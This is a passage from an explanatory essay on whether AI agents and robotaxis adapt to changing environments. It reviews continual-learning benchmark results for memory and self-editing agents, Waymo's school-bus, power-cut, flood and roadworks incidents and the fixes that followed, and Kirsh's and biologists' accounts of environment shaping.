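An agent that solved every new problem well but remembered nothing from one job to the next would still be hard to work with. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether agents get better over a series of related jobs. Its six tasks cover software engineering, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, databases, poker and sales forecasts. In each task, the jobs share hidden structure that an agent can learn only by doing them.

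In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The researchers gave the tables and columns obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and stored electronics prices as whole cents but all other prices as dollars. For each question, the agent may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries, and its reward is the share of these it doesn't use. It earns 0.2 if it needs 12 queries for an early question, and 0.8 if it later needs only 3 because it has learned how the database is organized.

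Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns. Some of what the agent has learned is now false, and it has to notice this, relearn those parts and keep the rest. This comes closer than ARC-AGI-3 to what the critics have in mind, because the environment changes after the agent has learned to deal with it.

A high reward does not prove that an agent has learned, since a strong model may do well from the first question. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier jobs and once starting fresh on every job. They then calculate

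normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

Suppose an agent's average reward is 0.55 with memory and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0. Memory added 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 25%. An agent that did equally well with and without memory would have a gain of zero, however high its reward, and one that did worse with memory would have a negative gain.

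The best gain in June 2026 was 25.4%, about the same as in this example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached it with the simplest approach, which leaves the whole history in the model's input. The other systems in the table manage memory more elaborately. With the notepad, the model rewrites a page of notes at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each job, and Claude Code is a programming harness that condenses long conversations.

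| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, which is true of most of their comparisons but not all. Mem0 tied with the full history on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with the notepad than with its full history (9.4% against 6.2%). Claude Code did best on the database task, with a gain of 43.6%. The margins of error are also several points wide. Still, the most expensive memory system was among the worst, so adding a memory system does not guarantee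 better learning.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also support keeping the original record rather than a summary, which is useful only if its author guessed correctly what would matter later. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won that contest's first prize for a paper describing a system that stores everything the model saw and did, and lets the model search the record with code.

Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs, even when feedback showed their answers were incorrect. For instance, an agent that decides early on that all prices are in dollars will overstate every electronics price a hundredfold until it revises that belief. In the disease task, agents hardly improved and seemed to follow misleading correlations, although experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern was learnable.

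Forgetting too readily would be no better. In the radio task, an agent maps which transmitters use a band of frequencies over the course of 90 scans. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so the agent should keep a silent one on its map. In the database task, however, it should drop a table name that no longer works. An agent has to understand the task to know what to conclude when something familiar disappears.

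Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first job after a change from the gain on later jobs under the new conditions. ACE and the full-history version of GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on the first job, so they carried over very little from earlier conditions. Nearly all their improvement came from repeated exposure to the current conditions. Sonnet with the notepad carried over the most but picked up new information less well. None of the systems changed its weights, so the study doesn't show whether weight updates would do better.

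### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents, which researchers call self-evolving agents, improve by editing their harness instead of just adding notes to it. After each task, the agent or a helper program revises the agent's instructions, stored memories or code based on what went right or wrong, while the model's weights don't change.

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three such methods, all using Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA rewrites one section of the agent's standing instructions. ReasoningBank saves a short memory of each completed task and retrieves the memory most similar to the current request. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, memory files and control code, but keeps an edit only if it improves results on a validation set. The researchers gave each agent blocks of 50 training tasks without telling it when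 a new block began. After each block, they tested the agent on separate tasks of every type, including types it had not yet seen.

The clearest failure came from two blocks of requests that looked alike. In the first, users left out information the agent needed, and the agent was supposed to ask for it. In the second, users supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. Before training, the agent asked for missing information in about 5% of cases. After the first block, the GEPA agent asked in 29.8% of cases, and its accuracy on these requests had risen by 15.5 percentage points. Training on the second block then taught it to act without asking. When retested on requests with missing information, it asked in only 11.2% of cases, and its accuracy was only 2.5 points above its starting level.

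The GEPA agent replaced one rule with its opposite. A person would have kept both lessons, asking if something was missing and otherwise going ahead.

ReasoningBank never overwrites a memory, but it had trouble with the same pair of blocks. The two kinds of request use the same tools and almost the same wording, so a similarity measure cannot distinguish them. After both blocks, the agent retrieved a memory of the wrong kind of request in 52% of the cases with missing information, and its improvement on those cases shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5.

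New rules also hurt performance on tasks the agent had not yet encountered. In the longest series, the GEPA agent first learned to explore databases thoroughly. It then scored 6.8 points lower than an untrained agent on requests with missing information, because it looked things up when it should have asked the user. Later it condensed seven sections of database advice into one, and by the end of the series it had lost a 4-point gain on one of the databases.

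| Method | Average gain on tasks just practised | Average loss on other tasks | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 6.2 points | 4.3 points | 3.7 points |
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |

(The net gain also counts tasks that improved without practice, so it isn't the difference between the other two columns.)

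All three methods improved the agent somewhat, but the method that led to the most learning also led to the most forgetting. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the model's weights were frozen. The agent forgot because its instructions for every task shared a single page with limited room.

Interference did not always occur. When the blocks came from very different fields (science experiments, then customer requests, then databases), GEPA added a new section for each and kept the old ones word for word, so the agent forgot nothing. But nobody had designed GEPA to do this, and in another series it condensed the old sections instead.

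Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this separation a rule in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*. Their method, EFRE, keeps several sets of instructions and checks every proposed edit against examples the set already handles. If the limit is a 10% drop, a set that scores 80 on old examples must still score at least 72 after the edit. An edit that lowers the score to 70 is rejected, even if it improves the current task. EFRE then tries to fit the lesson into another set, and creates a new one if it fits none of them. For each request, the model picks the set that seems most suitable.

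In a sequence of tasks that moved from tool use to financial questions to biology, the biology stage lowered EFRE's score on financial questions by 1.56 points and GEPA's by 25.10 points. Liu and colleagues also ran EFRE on Continual Learning Bench with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. EFRE averaged 36.3, compared with 29.5 for GEPA and 22.2 for plain in-context learning. These three results are comparable with one another but less so with the 25.4% from June, because the model and the agent software both differ. They show that a memory method can beat plain in-context learning when it protects what the agent already knows.

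### Different changes call for different methods

The studies so far mostly kept the weights frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, some that edit instructions and others that change weights, under the same conditions. Nearly all the experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They cover four ways an agent's world can change, and a different method did best in almost every one.

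The methods include GEPA, which edits the instructions. SDFT trains the weights on new examples while pulling the model towards the answers its previous version would have given. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each question several times and training favours the better attempts.

| What changes | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of task | Tool use, then financial questions, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three | GEPA improved quickly on finance, then lost almost all of it |
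| Individual facts | Wikipedia entries that changed between monthly snapshots | GRPO learned new facts without damaging unchanged ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A slow trend | Whether a share price rises after a company's annual report, 2015–2020 | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62% | GRPO and GEPA got worse on later years |
| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | Written advice and training on successful examples both helped | Success fell steeply as chains grew longer |

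No method did best on every task, and SDFT's results show why. SDFT keeps a model's answers close to its earlier ones, which helps when old knowledge remains valid, as with the lasting patterns in company reports. When a particular fact has changed, this works against the correction, and the compromise between old and new answers also damaged facts that had not changed. GRPO, by contrast, handled factual corrections well because each had a definite right answer, but it did worse on share prices, which are so noisy that training often rewarded a lucky guess.

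GEPA scored highest on the changed facts because it could write them directly into the instructions. But its score on unchanged facts dropped from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA optimised only for the changed facts, so it had no penalty for edits that lowered the score on the others.

The email test is the closest to ordinary use. An agent might have to create a label, rename it, and then apply the renamed label to a particular message, so each step in the chain depends on the result of the previous one. Qwen3-8B failed every chain longer than one step until the researchers trained it on successful runs by a stronger agent. It then completed 40.0% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step ones. Giving a larger Qwen model a playbook of advice from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.

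### When the old rule still applies

An agent that learns an updated rule may still need the old one. For example, a company may change its procedure for new software while some customers still use the old release. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests situations like this with chains of tasks in which the aim stays the same but the conditions change.

In one chain, the agent has to publish a web page at a given address. Successive versions change how it must deploy the page, where the files go, who has permission to edit them, and which branch of the code it may use. Other chains follow real software projects through successive updates. A third group consists of long conversations in which a user's preferences change unannounced. For example, someone who loves strenuous hikes might stop after an injury and later take up gentle trail walks. The best suggestion depends on the whole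 sequence, so an agent that had stored only "avoids hiking" would get it wrong.

Agents averaged 39.6% across the three groups. On the command-line tasks, which include the web page, GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of individual versions but completed only 31.8% of chains, which required solving every version. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer versions (53.8%) but completed more chains (39.3%), so its successes were more consistent.

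These figures overstate the difficulty of adapting. If GPT-5.5 had a 62.8% chance of solving each of five versions, independently of the others, it would complete about 10% of chains. It completed three times as many, so its failures were concentrated in certain chains. Some of those tasks were probably too hard for it in any version. Each command-line task also comes with its own complete instructions, so an agent can solve it without remembering the previous version.

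The conversations depend much more on memory. Xu and colleagues found that most memory systems store only the latest state and lose both the earlier rule and the reason it changed. Their remedy, EvoMem, keeps the agent's ordinary memory and adds a permanent log of revisions. Each entry records the memory's contents before and after a change, the reason for the change and the evidence that prompted it. For the hiker, the log would show that the rule against hiking came from an injury, which makes it easier to see that the rule may lapse after recovery.

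EvoMem raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points and chain accuracy by 3.7. The effect was larger for GPT-5.5 on the command-line tasks, where completed chains rose from 31.8% to 45.5%. But the agent in those tests had no lasting memory to begin with, so part of that improvement may come from having any record of earlier versions at all.

### Adapting within a task and across tasks

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, keeping more of the record helps an agent because almost everything it has observed concerns the game it is playing, and it can usually test its latest guess with its next move. Over a series of different tasks, the agent also has to judge where a lesson applies and whether it is still true. Neither skill at working out new situations nor a larger memory provides that judgement. Lessons carried across tasks can do harm, as they did when the GEPA agent followed database rules in conversations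 where it should have asked the user a question.

Premise 3 is therefore no longer true of unfamiliar environments that stay the same while the agent explores them, but it is still partly true of environments that keep changing. In changing environments, agents with frozen weights usually improved with experience, which AlphaGo Zero could not do after its training ended, but the improvements were modest and new lessons often displaced old ones. The tests of changing environments mostly used models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3-8B, which are older or much smaller than the ones that solved ARC-AGI-3, so the strongest models of December 2026 may well do better. Low scores can also become out of date quickly, as when a better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the model.

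## Whether self-driving cars adapt to the road

Premise 2 pairs AlphaGo Zero with self-driving cars, whose surroundings change constantly without anyone arranging it as a test. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

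### How a robotaxi drives

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. Its cameras show colours, signs and brake lights. Its radar measures how fast things are moving, and its lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Software combines these readings and compares them with a stored map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The comparison shows exactly where the car is and which objects, such as the van, are not permanent parts of the street.

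Next, the software predicts several possible movements for each road user and estimates how likely each one is. Here the cyclist may swing out around the van or wait behind it. A planner then compares the car's options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it assigns a penalty of 100 to a conflict with the cyclist and 4 to a short wait. If the cyclist has a 70% chance of swinging out, overtaking has an expected penalty of 70, so the car waits. If the chance is only 1%, the expected penalty is 1, so the car overtakes. Real planners weigh many more factors and repeat the calculation many times a second, but the example shows that a different prediction can reverse a decision even if the planner's priorities stay the same.

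When the software's confidence is low, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives the car information or advice but doesn't drive it. Engineers define the car's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it may drive. A geofence marks the boundary of the permitted area, and the domain can also exclude certain kinds of road or weather.

Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human intervention, but only within the conditions it was designed for. It must also be able to stop safely by itself if something fails. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere, in all conditions, but the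 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that none exists yet.

### Detailed maps or end-to-end learning

Waymo maps an area in detail before offering rides there. Some of its competitors hope to avoid most of this work with end-to-end systems, in which one large neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. If such a network learned general skills from enough varied driving, it could handle an unmapped street much as a person handles an unfamiliar one. Tesla, the best-known company to take this approach, also uses only cameras, which WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes as a bet on lower costs and larger fleets.

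A detailed map can warn a car about a stop sign hidden behind a tree, but it becomes outdated when a road crew moves a lane. An end-to-end network relies less on information that can become outdated, but engineers may struggle to work out why it made a mistake because it has no separate prediction or planning stage to inspect.

The difference between Waymo and Tesla is also smaller than it sounds. Waymo's prediction software must handle people and vehicles that aren't on any map, and its researchers published an experimental end-to-end model, EMMA, in 2024. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 inside a geofence, with an employee in each car. A system that needs no detailed map may still need testing in each new city before anyone can trust it to drive there unsupervised.

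### How one car's experience reaches the rest

A robotaxi company can use one car's near miss to improve every car in its fleet, whereas a human driver's lesson from a near miss mostly stays with that driver. The car records its sensor data and decisions, and staff review events that look unusual. Engineers look for the cause, gather similar cases, and retrain a network or change the code. They replay the original scene and many variations of it in simulation to check that the new version handles them without getting worse at something else. If it passes, the company releases it to the fleet in stages.

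Faults reach the whole fleet in the same way. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA based the investigation on one incident, but because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, it judged that the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents was high.

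### The school-bus failures

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm from its side. Texas law requires drivers approaching it to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's software already made its cars do this, but it also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.

In August 2025 Waymo released a version of its driving software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which also contains most of the dates below.

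| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 25 September – 14 November | Waymo receives 12 traffic citations for the behaviour |
| October | Engineers notice a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the fix ahead of schedule |
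| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The first repair took 56 days from the first known event to the last updated car. No car hit anyone because of the fault. But a citation could not change how any car drove until engineers acted on the problem, so the fleet kept repeating the mistake, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied with a request to keep its cars off the roads at school pick-up and drop-off times.

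The cars got worse because their developers had changed one part of the software and missed its effect on another, not because anything about school buses had changed. The case is therefore good evidence that the cars depend on their developers to notice and correct faults, but weak evidence that they cannot cope with a changing road.

The January case had a different cause. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The car behaved correctly until a person gave it false information, but a system that could reliably recognise the flashing lights would not have needed the assistant's answer.

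Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not yet established whether the software, the remote assistants or something else caused the incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The 56 days measure how long it took to install the fix, and the problem itself may have lasted much longer.

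### When the road itself changed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that this worked at more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and with so many signals out, the requests piled up.

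For example, if the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and sixteen arrive, the queue grows by six a minute. After ten minutes, sixty cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait six minutes for an answer, probably in the middle of a junction. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately.

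Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to its depots in stages. Within days it was sending the fleet an update with information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. The cars' basic rule had worked despite the change, and the problem was a confirmation procedure that staff had designed for a smaller fleet and smaller power cuts.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car faced a situation similar to the one in Nadin's question about a bridge that a storm has washed away. It came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company applied an interim remedy to 3,791 vehicles the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely.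 Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

This response protected passengers quickly, but did so by narrowing the conditions in which the cars drove. Avoiding flooded roads is sensible, and Sternberg counts selecting a better environment as part of intelligence, but here Waymo's staff made the selection rather than the cars.

That spring, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. They had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

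| Change on the road | What the cars did | First response | Longer-term fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Crossed most junctions, but some waited too long for confirmation | Service paused during the power cut | Fleet-wide updates began within days |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | One car slowed but drove into the water | Risky roads and weather excluded the same day | Still in development after 16 days |
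| Roadworks in Phoenix, April 2026 | Six cars passed closure signs | Freeway driving restricted | Better awareness of closures, before the Bay Area events |
| Roadworks in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Seven cars drove between cones | Freeway driving restricted the next day | New software on every driverless car after 42 days |

The April changes did not prevent the May events, in which cars got into the roadworks a different way. In both places, cars also repeated one another's mistake within a day. Because the cars share software, a correction eventually reaches all of them, but the process was too slow to stop the next car from repeating the first one's error.

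### Car, fleet or company

Whether this counts as adaptation depends on which agent we mean. Individual cars adjust constantly to traffic, and they performed adequately when San Francisco's junctions went dark, without anyone redesigning them. But these responses came from earlier training and programming. A car that drives into a flood does not learn by itself to be more cautious about water the following week.

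The fleet as a whole improves with experience, and the improvement lasts. But according to Waymo's recall filings, staff diagnose each problem and decide what to change. Of the five kinds of adaptation described earlier, this is closest to retraining, which doesn't count because people carry out the redesign.

If the agent is the whole company, including its staff, then it clearly adapts. This proves little about AI, since a taxi firm with human drivers would adapt too. Human drivers also depend on other people, including instructors, road engineers and the police, but a driver fined for passing a school bus can stop for the next one without returning to driving school. Many do not, so the comparison concerns what a driver can learn from one event, not how well people behave on average.

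The division of work is also partly a choice. The usual reasons for freezing a tested system are stronger for a fleet of thousands of cars, where learning one wrong thing could kill somebody. The human approval steps therefore don't show whether a fleet could learn without them, and because of them there is little public evidence that it could.

### New cities and snow

Waymo has quickly expanded the area where its cars operate. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Access in those three cities was gradual at first. In October, the company opened the service to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). It also added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the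 Bay Area within about a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Waymo's driverless service has grown beyond a small demonstration. It gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, but an empty car has to handle the same roads.

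Waymo took about a year to open a public service in Denver, which gives some idea of how long a new city takes. *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported in July 2026 that fully autonomous rides would start there within weeks, ten months after Waymo had arrived, and the public service opened in September. A competent human driver who moved to Denver could start the same day. But a company entering a city also needs depots, staff and good relations with the local authorities, so the year doesn't measure how long the software needed to adjust.

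Snow is a harder test because it hides lane markings and kerbs, covers sensors and lengthens stopping distances. Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was extending their abilities to snowier winters. In October 2026, Waymo began testing cars in downtown Detroit with nobody inside to take over (Kast and Grainer, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, 2026).

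WJR describes the coming Michigan winter as potentially one of the industry's toughest tests, for Tesla as well as Waymo. Denver's public service has not yet been through a full winter either. Waymo has deliberately prepared for snow, so if its cars do well, that will show that the method extends to conditions very different from Phoenix's, but not that a car trained only in Phoenix could have worked out how to drive in snow.

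### What the crash figures measure

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
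| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes with injuries over that distance, 841 fewer than the total of about 1,023 expected at the human crash rate.

The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for streets other than freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report roughly a third of them. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard.

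These are the company's own calculations, though peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The IIHS study is an independent check on an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's later figure. The overall result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

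Both sets of figures are evidence against the claim that self-driving cars work only in fixed settings, if "fixed" means settings where nothing unplanned happens. In 271 million miles, the cars must have met a great many situations that nobody had scripted, such as pedestrians stepping out unexpectedly or other drivers breaking the rules. A system that could only repeat responses to familiar scenes would probably have crashed far more often.

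But the figures do not measure how the cars would perform outside their permitted conditions. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that the data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped. The data also include little or no driving in snow. When staff keep cars away from flood-prone roads, the data omit the hardest miles. Crash rates also do not count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

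Premise 2 is therefore wrong about the streets but largely right about the learning. Waymo sets the cars' goal and possible actions and limits the conditions they drive in, but it does not control what happens within those limits. The cars handle much of what happens by themselves. When they cannot, people usually have to make the lasting improvements.

### Fitting the road to the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's explanation for such successes gives the machines less credit. In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space in which a robot can work successfully. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi extends the idea and uses "enveloping" to mean fitting an environment to a machine's abilities. His standard example is the dishwasher. Nobody needs a robot that washes plates at a sink as a person does, because a much simpler machine works well inside a box built around it. People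 load the plates to suit the machine.

On this view, driverless cars spread because their surroundings become easier for them to handle, not because engineers have reproduced a human driver's intelligence. If so, people are doing for the cars the shaping of the environment that critics associate with intelligence.

Robotaxis fit this description in some respects. A detailed map reduces what the car has to work out on the street, though it doesn't change the street itself. A geofence and weather restrictions keep the car away from conditions it handles badly. People around the cars also have to adjust. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its vehicles.

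In other respects, cities have done little to envelop Waymo's cars. The cars share ordinary streets with cyclists, delivery vans and human drivers, without needing their own lane, and they read traffic lights and signs designed for people. A city that fully enveloped its driverless cars might broadcast every signal and roadwork to them by radio. But the cars in San Francisco had to recognise dark traffic lights with their own sensors, and those in Phoenix drove past closure signs.

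Human drivers also depend on a prepared environment. People drive badly on rough tracks at 60 miles an hour, so governments have paved and straightened roads, painted lanes and put up barriers. From the 1920s, American cities increasingly confined pedestrians to crossings so that cars could move faster. School buses have stop arms because drivers do not reliably notice children. If depending on a prepared environment showed that self-driving cars lack intelligence, it would show the same about human drivers.

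This reply answers Floridi's point about dependence better than his point about who prepares the roads. People changed the roads to make up for their limitations, whereas Waymo's cars have not painted lanes or redrawn their own geofence. People can also still drive, though more slowly, where this preparation is missing. During the San Francisco power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, while Waymo sent its cars back to the depot. The city had also advised residents to stay at home, however, so the difference was not absolute.

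## What it means to shape an environment, and how to measure it

When critics say that intelligent beings shape their environment, they mean changes like repainting lanes, which road crews do to make the road suit drivers better. Cars also change the road by wearing ruts into the asphalt, but the ruts are a side effect that helps nobody. Waymo's staff keep their fleet off roads that are likely to flood, which doesn't change the roads at all. Anyone who defends premise 1 has to distinguish these cases.

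### Adapting, moving and rebuilding

*Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, a 1996 paper by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, lists three ways a creature can improve its chances: adapting to its environment, moving to a new one, or changing the one it is in. Sternberg's definition of intelligence names the same three, but Kirsh also explains that changing the environment helps because no body suits every task. A build that makes an animal very fast on flat ground is unlikely to make it agile on rocks, but an animal that can clear a path through the rocks can make more use of the body it already has.

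Kirsh describes a task as a network of states joined by actions in order to say exactly what rebuilding changes. When a bird builds a nest, one state might be a half-finished wall and an empty beak, and the bird can then fetch any of several nearby twigs. Each action leads to another state, and some states count as a finished nest. Actions internal to the task move the bird through the existing network, while external actions change the network by adding or removing states and links or by changing how much effort a step takes.

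Tools are his clearest example. New Caledonian crows bite twigs from trees, make them into hooks, and use them to search holes that their beaks can't reach. The hook adds links that lead from a hungry crow to an insect. Tidying up instead removes bad states. If someone always puts the clean glasses back in the cupboard, nobody has to search the house for one.

By this standard, AlphaGo Zero did not shape its environment. Each stone it placed changed the board, but only by moving the game from one position to another that the rules already allowed. Adding a row to the board or agreeing with the opponent to play a different game would have been an external action, which the program could not take.

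Kirsh also counts some actions that change nothing physical. A beaver may reject a stream that looks hard to dam and search for an easier one. Chess players prefer opponents of similar strength, so novices never meet most of the positions that experts face. In both cases the creature gets an easier task by selecting among environments that already exist. Kirsh notes that in true redesign, the creature stays where it is and causes the change, so damming a stream counts as shaping, but rejecting one is selection.

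Shaping can also make a task easier to think about. Kirsh watched an eighteen-month-old girl who had already solved a wooden puzzle twice. When he gave it to her upside down, she tried the bird in two wrong places, found the right one with some effort, then turned the board the right way up and quickly placed the other pieces. Turning the board made the puzzle match her memory, though it brought no piece closer to its slot. In a pilot study, he asked adults to find the longest of twenty sticks. When they could not touch or move the sticks, they took over 55% more time and made more than three times as many errors. An AI agent that writes notes to a file does something similar if we treat the file as part of its environment. If we treat the file as part of the agent, writing the notes changes the agent instead.

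The boundaries of a task are similarly hard to draw. Laying branches across a stream is internal to the task of building a dam but external to the task of escaping predators, which the resulting pond makes easier. Whether an action shapes the environment therefore depends on the goal being considered. Kirsh accepts this and says that researchers should draw the boundary wherever it best explains the behaviour. A change that helps with one task can also harm another, as when an animal leaves a nutcracking stone in a handy place and the stone alerts predators.

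### What biologists mean by niche construction

Biologists study the same activity over many generations. *An introduction to niche construction theory* defines niche construction as organisms actively modifying their own and each other's evolutionary niches. A beaver's pond protects it from predators and stores its winter food. Its offspring inherit the tendency to build, and they may also grow up in the pond, which biologists call ecological inheritance. They disagree about how much niche construction adds to evolutionary theory. In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), a leading advocate and a group of sceptics debate whether it is a process on a par with natural selection.

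The biological term "niche construction" covers more than shaping. It includes plants casting shade and slowing the wind, and *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points out that in its broadest form, niche construction need not benefit the organism. For the argument about intelligence, shaping has to meet three conditions: the agent's actions change something outside it, the change makes the agent's goals easier to reach, and the agent acts as it does because of that benefit.

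The last condition rules out lucky side effects. One test is whether the agent would behave differently if the change stopped helping. A farmer would stop clearing a path that no longer led anywhere. Beavers do less well on this test. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that they piled building material over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, where a dam was no use to them. Their building has a purpose of a kind, but it comes largely from evolution, which favoured beavers that responded to that sound.

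The critics would presumably like to count the beaver as a shaper. But if a history of natural selection can supply the beaver's purpose, it's hard to see why a history of reward in training could not supply a program's purpose. The critics could require the individual to understand the benefit, but that would exclude the beaver and many of the other animals that biologists cite.

### Predictions that change what they predict

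A machine-learning model can change its environment a great deal without meeting the last condition. For example, a navigation app predicts the fastest way home from a concert, thousands of drivers follow its advice, and the road fills up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their main example, a bank's model rates an applicant as having a high risk of default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

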